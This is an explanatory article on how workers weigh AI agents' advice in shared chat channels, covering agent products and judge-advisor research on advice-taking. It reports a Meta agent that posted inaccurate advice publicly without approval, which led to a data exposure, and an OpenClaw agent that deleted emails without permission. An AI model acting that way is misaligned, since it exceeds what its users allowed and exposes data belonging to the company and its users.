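# How people weigh advice from AI agents in shared workplace channels

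## What happens when an AI agent answers a question in a team's channel?

An AI agent is a language-model system that can reply to prompts and also take steps on its own, such as searching files or posting a message. By 2026, several software companies were selling agents that work in shared channels, which here means the chat rooms, threads and internal forums that many colleagues read and post in. (Workplace chat services also use the term more narrowly, for a channel that spans two organisations.) When an employee asks a question in a shared channel, the agent's answer appears below it, where a colleague's answer would have appeared.

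In a private chat with a chatbot, the person reading the answer also wrote the prompt and knows what it left out. When an agent answers in a team's channel, most readers have to decide how much weight to give an answer that someone else requested, or that nobody requested, often while busy with something else.

### The Meta incident

A case at Meta in March 2026 shows what can happen when a reader acts on an agent's wrong answer. Jyoti Mann of The Information first reported it, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) then added a fuller statement from the company.

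A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, compared this agent to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on their own. Only the engineer was supposed to see the analysis, but the agent posted it on the forum as a public reply without the engineer's approval. The advice was inaccurate, and an employee who followed it gave Meta staff access to company and user data that they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

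The accounts differ in some details, including who acted on the advice. The Verge says "an employee" did, while Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* say it was the person who had asked the question. If the asker did act on the answer, that matters because someone who doesn't know the answer is badly placed to spot a wrong one. ITPro also reports that the exposure lasted over two hours. Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company had no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made any of the data public.

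Several headlines called the agent "rogue", a word that conflates a failure of control over the software with a failure of reliance. The agent posted without permission, and a person then followed its wrong answer. Clayton stressed that the agent took no technical action beyond posting text, something a human could also have done. By contrast, when an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission a month earlier, the harm didn't depend on anyone believing the agent. Retellings can easily leave out the human step. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, omits the employee who acted on the agent's bad advice before the data was exposed.

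An approval step might have prevented the incident. The Verge points out that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. But the engineer could also have glanced at a plausible analysis and approved it, and the same wrong answer would then have been posted on the forum with a person's approval.

Meta's explanation places responsibility mainly on the reader. Clayton told The Verge that the employee dealing with the system was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot", citing a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

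This account comes from the company itself, which has an interest in tracing the fault to one person's judgement. The phrase "the employee interacting with the system" is also slightly ambiguous. It could mean the engineer who started the agent, but that engineer obviously knew it was a bot, so the statement only has a point if it means the person who took the advice. That makes it an awkward defence, because the employee followed the advice despite the notice and despite knowing what it meant. One case can't establish whether labels change what readers do in general, but it does show that knowing a bot wrote the advice doesn't always stop someone from following it. The employee may also have assumed that the engineer had read the bot's analysis before it was posted, and neither of Clayton's two grounds rules that out.

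### How an agent takes part: Claude Tag

Meta's agent posted when it should not have. Some commercial products are now designed to post without being asked. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched for Slack on 23 June 2026, is a well-documented example. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) described Claude as joining a channel "as a team member" and reported that an internal version was already producing 65% of the Anthropic product team's code. The product was still in public beta in early December 2026.

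The simplest way to involve the agent is to tag it by typing @Claude in a message with a request. Anthropic illustrates this with an invented thread in a channel of 19 members. At 9:02, Jordan asks what is still open before a product launch. Claude acknowledges the request within the minute and posts a checklist, which it updates while it reads 14 threads and compares them with the launch plan. At 9:06, a colleague, Sam, tells it to include some vendor quotes. Sam doesn't need to tag Claude again, because anyone in the channel can steer a task once it is under way. At 9:08, Claude reports that eight items are closed and three are open, the oldest of which is waiting on the legal department.

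So one person framed the question, another changed it halfway, and 17 others who did neither can read the answer. The answer can also rest on less than readers assume. When someone tags Claude partway into an existing thread, it receives only a window of the thread's messages, and the software filters out replies from other bots. Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical in long threads. A colleague who sees only the finished reply has no obvious way to tell which messages it was based on.

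Claude always responds when tagged, but it also replies to some untagged messages. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* describes the rules as of July 2026. Claude receives every new message in a thread it has already joined. At the top level of a channel, it replies "sometimes", when it can answer a question or pick up a task. At first, a small classifier made that decision by looking at each new message alone and returning a yes or a no. An August 2026 update removed the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), the model now uses context from across the channel, its stored notes and its standing instructions to choose one of four actions. It can reply immediately if the answer is short, verifiable and new to the channel. It can open a thread and begin longer work there, or pass the message to a task it is already running. It can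 also post nothing, which Anthropic says is right for most messages in most channels.

In the company's example of the second move, two engineers are working on the same bug. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts evidence for it, but neither message asks for anything. The old classifier read each message separately and took no action on either. The new version starts an investigation, then opens a thread and brings both engineers into it.

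The first move requires an answer that is verifiable and new to the channel, but "verifiable" means only that somebody could check the answer, not that anybody has. And because the answer is new to the channel, readers will often have no memory of their own to test it against. Anthropic grades the model's choices against a rubric that covers how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in the response, and whether some person is better suited to reply. That should filter out some bad answers, but the replies in Anthropic's sample threads don't show how confident Claude was. The company also reports that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond, but gives neither a baseline nor a description of the test. The figure doesn't measure how often the answers are right or what people do with them.

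Any member of a channel can switch off the "Respond automatically" setting, after which Claude posts there only when someone tags it. In the December 2026 version of the settings, a control for replies without a mention is on a page linked from the footer of Claude's channel replies. Members can also tell Claude in plain language to leave a thread alone, or remove it from the channel altogether. If about 100 top-level messages go by without a post from Claude, it stops reading them until someone tags it. These controls reduce the number of unprompted posts, but each remaining post is as persuasive as before.

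### Whose account, and whose access

Claude posts in channels from its own account, and Slack shows an "APP" badge beside its name. According to the July 2026 documentation, the name "Claude" alone marks a reply from its general presence in the channel, including unprompted replies. A name such as "Claude [debugging a failing deploy]" marks a reply from a session working on that task. Readers who don't know this convention will probably just see two versions of the same name.

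*Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), by Anthropic's Noah Zweben, explains the company's practical reasons for giving the agent a separate account. A personal assistant can borrow its user's permissions, but when three engineers and a product manager are all giving instructions in a channel, there is no right answer to whose permissions the agent should borrow. Agents also act on schedules and events, sometimes long after the person who set the task has logged off. An administrator therefore gives the agent its own credentials for each system, channel by channel, and those systems log the agent's actions under its own accounts.

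This arrangement labels answers honestly, because nobody's name appears on words they didn't write. But it can also make answers harder to check. If a channel has access to a code repository, a member who doesn't can still ask Claude to read it, a feature that Zweben himself calls unusual. That member can't open the source to check the answer, so they can either trust it or ask a colleague who has access.

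### Comparable agents in Slack and Teams

Claude Tag is one of many agents that people can use in a shared channel. Slack lets members add agents from outside developers to a channel and mention them as they would a teammate, with replies either public or visible only to the person who asked. On its help page, Slack warns that agents can be wrong and advises people to use human judgement "when appropriate", without specifying when that is. In August 2026 Slack listed Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Vercel among the coding agents that people can tag from any conversation. Slack also has its own agent, Slackbot. Slack presents the option to tag Slackbot into a channel as available, but in August 2026 Slack's owner, Salesforce, still described it as "coming soon" in *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter*. Slack advertises that everyone will be "working from the same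 answer", which is attractive when the answer is right but means that everyone shares the mistake when it is wrong.

Microsoft's equivalent in its Teams chat service is Channel Agent, which Microsoft still described as being in public preview in October 2026. Each channel can have one. It answers questions using the channel's messages, meeting transcripts and, where administrators allow it, web searches. An update announced in March lets it post messages directly to a channel (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works*, Teams treats the agent like a channel member, so it joins the channel's meetings automatically. The document also says the agent may share context across information barriers, which are restrictions companies set between departments that must not exchange information. The agent does not work in channels with outside guests.

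In the Microsoft product, only people with a paid Copilot subscription can put questions to the agent, but channel members without one still see everything it posts. They can act on an answer but can't ask the agent where it came from. The agent also takes the channel's name. In a channel called "Budget", an answer about the budget would come from "Budget", and a new employee might take it for the official word.

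Other makers' agents differ mostly in who decides when they respond. Dust's *Slack Auto-Reply without @mention* describes a mode in which an agent responds to all messages in a selected channel. The mode is meant for support and question channels where each message should get an answer. Guru lets administrators choose, for each channel, whether its agent answers all messages or only those that mention it, and whether it responds to people, bots or both. Regular users don't configure anything. Google has deployed its own Team Agent. Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026) reported in July that Block, a payments company, had released an open-source work chat in which agents have their own identities and permissions.

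It is hard to say how common this is. Microsoft (2026) said in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them. That total covers all kinds of agents, many of which may never post in a channel. The direction is clearer, as by December Microsoft (2026) was inviting customers to bring agents into chats, channels and meetings "as digital teammates".

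### Three ways a machine's words reach a reader

The products above mostly show the agent's name on what it writes. Readers can also encounter machine-written answers in other ways, and it helps to have a term for each way.

In an own-name post, the agent writes a message and posts it from its own account. The standard example is a Claude reply with its badge. Readers who look can see that a machine wrote the text, but they usually can't see whether a person checked it.

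In a through-account post, the agent writes a message and posts it through a person's account, so it appears under that person's name. An agent can do this whenever it works with its user's own credentials, as personal assistants usually do. Claude Tag also works this way outside channels, in one-to-one direct messages, where it uses the person's own connected tools and most of the resulting work carries that person's name. The person named on a post may have approved the exact words, or may have started a task and left.

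Some messages fall between these two. When Claude posts in a different channel from the one where it received the request, it adds a line such as "Sent by Claude in #team-eng on behalf of @jordan". The person named is whoever last addressed Claude in the original thread. In the launch example, that might well be Sam, who only added a detail, even though Jordan set the task. If the request came through a direct message, the person named is whoever approved the post. Their approval means they agreed to the message being sent, but not necessarily that they checked the facts.

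In a pasted post, a person copies machine text into the channel as their own. The chat service doesn't add a software badge, because it treats the text as typed by that person. Tools make it easy to post machine text this way. Slack, for example, promotes Slackbot's ability to "draft content in your voice". Pasted posts vary widely in how much thought the person put into them. Readers see the poster's name and photograph whether the poster is an expert who tested every line or someone who copied the first answer they got.

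In each situation, readers can be wrong about who wrote a post. People overlook badges, and they also suspect colleagues of using AI when those colleagues wrote every word themselves. The Meta post is hard to classify because neither The Decoder nor The Verge reports whose name appeared at the top. It had a disclaimer in the footer, and The Decoder reports that it carried an AI-generated label. If the agent's name was at the top, it was an own-name post. If the engineer's name was there, the employee who followed the advice saw a colleague's name before reaching the disclaimer.

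### Overreliance and under-reliance

Overreliance means following wrong advice, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, suppose an agent says in a channel that staff can claim taxi fares without a receipt, when the company's rules require one. A colleague reads the answer, throws away their receipt and can't get the fare reimbursed.

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people reject correct advice or give it less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, an agent correctly reports that a client has moved a deadline to an earlier date, Thursday, and links to the client's message. A colleague assumes the agent has confused two projects, doesn't open the link, and misses the deadline.

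Each definition has two halves, and they can come apart. An agent that is right nine times in ten deserves a good deal of weight, and a reader who gives it exactly that much will still be misled now and then. A bad outcome therefore shows overreliance only in the first sense. The employee at Meta followed wrong advice, so that much is settled. Whether the employee also gave the agent more credit than it had earned depends on how often it had been right about similar questions, and a single incident can't supply that number. (With sensitive data at stake, checking would have been sensible even for a very good agent.)

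Underreliance is also much less likely to be recorded. When someone ignores a correct answer and spends the afternoon working it out again, nobody files an incident report. The public record will therefore make overreliance look more common, whether or not it is. To find out which error is more common, researchers need a setting where they know the right answers in advance and can watch what people do with the advice.

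## How do experiments measure the weight a person gives to advice?

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the method that most psychologists now use. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final estimate. The judge and the advisor usually never talk, so researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the effects of conversation.

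In a typical experiment, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering all 15 questions, the students saw each one again with their own first answer and an answer from another student, identified only by a letter, and then gave a final answer. A computer picked this advice at random from 50 earlier answers, so its quality varied about as much as if the students had asked their classmates. Yaniv never showed them the correct dates, but paid a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

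Researchers sum up what the judge did with the advice in one number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an employee expects a data migration to take 40 hours, an agent estimates 80, and the employee settles on 60. The employee has moved 20 of the 40 hours between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Staying at 40 would give a weight of 0, and switching to 80 would give a weight of 1.

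### How much weight would be right?

Whether 0.5 is a sensible weight depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for a simple case. They assume that neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and that the two people's errors are independent, so that knowing one person's mistake would tell you nothing about the other's. What matters then is each person's error variance, which is the average squared distance between their estimates and the truth. If w is the weight on the advice, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

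(1 − w)² × judge's variance + w² × advisor's variance

and this is smallest when

w = judge's variance / (judge's variance + advisor's variance)

So advice deserves more weight when the advisor is more accurate, and also when the judge is less accurate.

For example, if a judge's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 and an advisor's have a spread of 10, the variances are the squares of these numbers, 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If the advisor's spread is 30 instead, the advisor's variance is 900 and the best weight falls to 400/1,300, or about 0.31. The table gives the expected squared error for several ways of using the advice.

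| What the judge does | Accurate advisor (spread 10) | Inaccurate advisor (spread 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice (weight 0) | 400 | 400 |
| Averages the two estimates (weight 0.5) | 125 | 325 |
| Adopts the advice (weight 1) | 100 | 900 |
| Uses the best weight | 80 (weight 0.8) | about 277 (weight about 0.31) |

Someone who always averages their own estimate with the advisor's gives too little weight to an accurate advisor and too much to an inaccurate one. We therefore can't tell whether a given weight reflects overreliance or under-reliance without knowing something about the advisor's accuracy.

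Averaging is never the best option in the table, but it is never a very bad one. Bednarik and Schultze's formulas imply that averaging the two estimates is better than picking one of them unless one person's variance is more than three times the other's. The judge's variance is four times the accurate advisor's, so adopting that advisor's estimate outright is better than averaging. The inaccurate advisor's variance is only 2.25 times the judge's, so averaging in even this advice is better than ignoring it.

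Nobody knows these variances exactly, so Bednarik and Schultze also looked at judges who are wrong about how their accuracy compares with the advisor's. If the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting the estimates by perceived accuracy still beats averaging, even when the judge over- or underestimates the difference by 50%. Averaging does better when the two people are about equally accurate, or when the judge can hardly tell who is more accurate. A reader can therefore use an agent's estimates well with only a rough idea of how accurate it is.

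The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend in a workplace. If an agent and an employee both rely on the same outdated page of the company wiki, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. To allow for this, let c be the correlation between their errors multiplied by both spreads. The expected squared error then gains an extra term, 2w(1 − w)c, and the best weight becomes

w = (judge's variance − c) / (judge's variance + advisor's variance − 2c)

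If the judge's and advisor's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the accurate advisor rises from 0.8 to 1, so the judge's own estimate no longer adds anything. The best weight for the inaccurate advisor falls from 0.31 to about 0.14. The expected squared error is then 386, only slightly below the 400 from ignoring the advice, while averaging the two estimates would give 475. When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but combining their estimates helps less than it would if their errors were uncorrelated. If both share a bias, such as always guessing too low by the same amount, no weight can remove it.

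People don't seem to account well for whether opinions are independent. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions when they conflict, yet put some trust in agreement between opinions that aren't independent. A colleague who backs up an agent's answer adds little evidence if the colleague got the answer from the same agent.

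### Why people favour their own estimates

In Yaniv's experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. An even split, a weight of 0.5, is a reasonable benchmark because the judges and advisors were similar students and nobody had information about who knew more. In Yaniv's sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830. A weight of 0.27 would move the final answer to about 1885, while an even split would bring it within two years of the correct answer, 1869.

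Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency egocentric discounting. People in their experiments could tell good advice from poor advice, but discounted both. In an earlier experiment by Harvey and Fischer (1997), people moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reported that people making numerical estimates usually move about a third of the way.

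The largest pooled estimate is a bit higher, with an average weight of 0.39. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) calculated it in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* from 346 results in 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. The true average may be lower, because their checks suggest that some studies with low weights were never published. They found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic a country's culture is. What people had heard about the advisor mattered most. The average weight was 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. When people knew nothing useful about the advisor, they gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain quantities (0.55) than on quantities with a definite answer (0.35).

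Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to how accurate they think an advisor is, not to how accurate the advisor really is. That may be right, but the evidence that actual accuracy has no effect is thin. The researchers could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of their main combined analysis.

People can still rely too much on some advisors when the average weight is 0.39. Suppose someone gave every advisor that weight. With the accurate advisor in the table above, their expected squared error would be about 164, roughly double the lowest achievable error of 80. With the inaccurate advisor, it would be about 286, close to the lowest achievable 277, but 0.39 would still be more weight than the advice deserved. Most of these studies used advice from people, so the average may not hold for AI agents.

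A lower weight does not always mean that people are more stubborn. Schultze (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, reanalysed an experiment in which some judges worked in pairs. The pairs gave advice only about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it. But the average of two independent estimates has half the variance of one estimate, so a pair should give a third, equally competent person a weight of one third, while an individual should give one half. The pairs' weight should therefore be two thirds of the individuals' weight, which is about what the experiment found. Schultze concludes that pairs and individuals were equally reluctant to take advice.

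Researchers agree less on why people discount advice at all. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. This predicts that people who know more about a subject will discount advice more, and Yaniv found that they did. But I don't think this finding can settle the question, because people who know more should give the average advisor less weight anyway.

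Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who are more sure of themselves give advice less weight, even when their confidence comes from something irrelevant, such as feeling powerful or working in a group. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements. This fits Yaniv's explanation, since people don't have direct access to the reasons behind a stranger's estimate, but people might also simply be attached to their own views.

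A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* prefers an evolutionary explanation, in which favouring your own view protects you from people who mislead you. They also point out that these explanations are compatible, and that pairs of people combine their opinions well when they can exchange reasons. AI agents often give reasons for their answers. If people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasoning behind it, they will probably discount a well-explained answer less, whether or not the explanation is correct.

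### Problems with the measure

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. Researchers have to leave those trials out, even though agreement may have made the judge more confident and less likely to check. The weight is also hard to interpret when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 41 and the final estimate is 44, the weight is 4, which makes little sense as a share.

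Sometimes people move away from the advice. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and ends at 36 has a weight of −0.1. Researchers commonly record this as 0, as if the person had ignored the advice, and Bailey and colleagues note that doing so raises the average weight. The effect is probably small in most studies. In Yaniv's experiment, over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

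A bigger problem is that very different responses can produce the same average weight. If ten people have an average weight of 0.4, they might all have moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or six might have ignored it while four adopted it completely. The difference matters if the advice is a wrong command to run on a company server, because in the second case four people run it.

This all-or-nothing behaviour is common in real data. In four experiments, Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice studies and found that the distribution of weights in each had three peaks. Himmelstein's model therefore has two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. A judge who compromises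 then chooses a weight between 0 and 1.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the results varied a lot between studies, and in some, people declined the advice more often than they compromised. A single average such as 0.39 is therefore a poor predictor of what any particular reader will do.

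The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first estimate. Yaniv found that people gave distant advice less weight. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed people two, four or eight opinions at once and found that they heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. Himmelstein reanalysed a study on distances between European capitals and found that people also discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate. Discounting distant advice gives some protection against absurd answers, but less against a wrong answer that looks plausible. The effect of distance also means that two studies can report different weights just because one of them used more extreme advice.

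### Counting overreliance when answers are right or wrong

Many questions in a workplace channel, such as whether a setting is safe to change, don't have numerical answers, so researchers can't measure how far a person's answer moves towards the advice. They can instead count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reader accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The reader's overreliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the underreliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. A study could also report the same 15 mistakes as 15% of all the questions, which sounds much less alarming, so it helps to check which total the study divided by.

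The reader in this example gets 77 answers correct by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones. Accepting everything would have produced 80 correct answers, with an overreliance rate of 100%. Rejecting everything would have reduced that rate to zero but produced only 20 correct answers. A safeguard that reduces overreliance can therefore still make decisions worse, and one of the two rates alone is not enough to rule this out.

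A person can also agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it, since they might have made the same mistake alone. To separate influence from coincidence, researchers can collect an answer before showing the advice and count how many people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They can also compare people who saw the advice with a similar group who didn't.

Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence that people discount advice when they choose between options than when they estimate quantities. They describe an experiment by Leong and Zaki in which people forecast whether a hypothetical share price would rise or fall, and relied on advisors more than the advisors' track records justified. The finding that people favour their own view comes mainly from numerical estimates, so it may not hold for the questions that colleagues usually ask an agent.

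### How a channel differs from the laboratory

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratory or online experiments. Of the 143 articles that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, about 82% used laboratory experiments, 22% used field data, and a few used both. The field researchers mostly studied when and from whom managers seek advice, often by asking managers to recall this afterwards. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice from such data because nobody recorded what the managers thought before they asked.

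Someone who asks a question in a channel often has no first estimate to record, which probably makes them depend more on the answer. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who hadn't made their own estimate gave final answers closer to the advice.

People can sometimes make better use of advice when they have no opinion of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. Some students knew the food, gave an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The rest saw six estimates but only a letter in place of the food's name, so they couldn't form their own view. The students who didn't know the food had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who did, but were less confident in their answers. The gap was almost the same in a second study, where nobody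 had to give a first estimate. People apparently form an opinion as soon as they have something to base it on, so a colleague who knows a little about the subject may discount an agent's answer even without having stated a view.

But the students who saw only a letter had six separate estimates to combine, and a simple average would have been off by only 55 calories. A person who has no opinion and gets one answer from an agent has nothing to combine it with, so if that answer is wrong, their final answer will probably be wrong too.

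Unprompted posts are another difference from experiments, but a limited one, because participants in most experiments don't choose whether to receive advice either. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but fewer than 5% of the studies they pooled looked at optional advice. Surprise alone probably matters little, since people in experiments have given unexpected advice almost the same weight as advice they knew was coming. Attention may be a larger difference. A participant has come to do the task and reads the advice when it appears, while an employee may skim an unprompted post between meetings or miss it.

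Colleagues in a workplace channel get little feedback to help them judge how accurate an agent is. The effects of a bad answer may appear weeks later in another department, where nobody connects them with the agent. Yaniv's students never learned the right answers either, but Yaniv knew them and could measure the errors.

The weight of advice measures only the change between a person's first and final answers to a single question, so it misses what people may learn from advice and carry over to later questions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that advice on some questions improved people's first estimates on later questions of the same type, especially when the advice was accurate. This happened even when people had no information about the advisor's accuracy. Someone who reads an agent's estimates every day might improve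 in the same way. Schultze and colleagues also raise the possibility that a person stuck with one inaccurate advisor could pick up that advisor's errors.

Finally, colleagues can read what people post in a workplace channel. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the judge and the advisor interacted only through a computer, and most studies kept them anonymous. A participant who makes a mistake typically loses a small bonus. In a channel, colleagues can see who asked, who accepted the answer and who objected, and they will continue to work together afterward. Kämmer and colleagues report that people are less likely to seek advice when they fear it will make them look incompetent, and the same fear could stop someone from questioning an answer in public. An employee might privately give an agent's answer very little weight but post nothing, and colleagues reading the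 thread would not know that anyone doubted it.

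## Do people give an AI's advice more or less weight than a colleague's?

Psychologists were studying whether people give more weight to advice from machines or from other people years before language models could be added to chat channels, and they found good evidence for both answers.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A model made the same predictions from the same data. One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Another group made 15 predictions of their own with the same feedback, a third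 did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for predicting ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

The people who had watched the model chose it less often, even though it was the better forecaster. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the studies about students, and 90–97% more in two studies where people ranked US states by airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both forecasters at work, 83% saw the model win, yet this group too was less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. (Among only those who had seen it win, the drop was still statistically clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.)

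Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and attributed it to people losing confidence more readily in a model than in a human after seeing mistakes. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had tested only themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect persisted in the last study, which replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's, so pride in one's own forecasts can't fully explain it.

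Some of the loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people in the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had watched the model perform guessed about 15. Many participants still bet on the human forecasters, who got only about 2 states exactly right. Watching the model didn't always have a large effect on people's choices. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had watched it chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

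### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They used the judge-advisor method and gave everyone the same advice, changing only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the correct weight. Participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it was the average guess of earlier participants.

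People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight.

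People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, while the algorithm used the estimates of all 314, and participants knew this. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. By the reasoning in the previous section, the right weights were about 0.5 and close to 1, so participants under-relied on both, and on the algorithm by a wider margin. Comparing the weight readers give an agent's advice with the weight they give a colleague's therefore can't settle whether they trust the agent too much.

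### Why both findings can be true

The two papers mostly measured people's responses at different points, before and after they had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw one, and neither did Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who preferred the model or were indifferent. Taken together, people seem to trust a machine a good deal at first, then quickly lose that trust when they see it fail. But Logg and colleagues cite earlier work on logic problems in which people kept siding with a computerised "expert system" after watching it err.

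People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% picked an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% picked it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's usual preference for their own judgment.

Expertise made a bigger difference. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 professionals who worked on US national security. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Because the professionals discounted the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants who received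 it. If the same holds in a workplace, an agent's answer in a channel for database questions will sway a new hire far more than the database administrator, even when the administrator could have learned something from it.

The weight people give AI advice may also depend on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis of studies comparing advice from generative AI with advice from people. Participants generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they only judged its quality. For example, they were more willing to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but rated AI plans just as highly when they didn't have to live by them. The preference for human advice also weakened when the matter felt remote from the person's own life.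 The summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

This seems to contradict the finding that people move further towards an algorithm's estimate, since moving your estimate is a way of acting on advice. The last finding may explain the difference, because guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph has little to do with your own life. In a channel, the person who asked has to act on the answer, while other members who see the same post can simply judge whether it sounds right.

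### Company AI, personal AI and a human expert

In newer experiments, researchers describe the machine as an AI system rather than an algorithm. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 students play a city manager for a university course assignment. In each round they forecast a figure, such as how many groups would apply for a city grant, then saw advice and forecast again. They were told the advice came from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI"), or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, so participants were responding to the idea of an AI advisor rather than to anything a language model had written.

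Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the first rounds, in which only one source gave advice, in two ways.

| Described source | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

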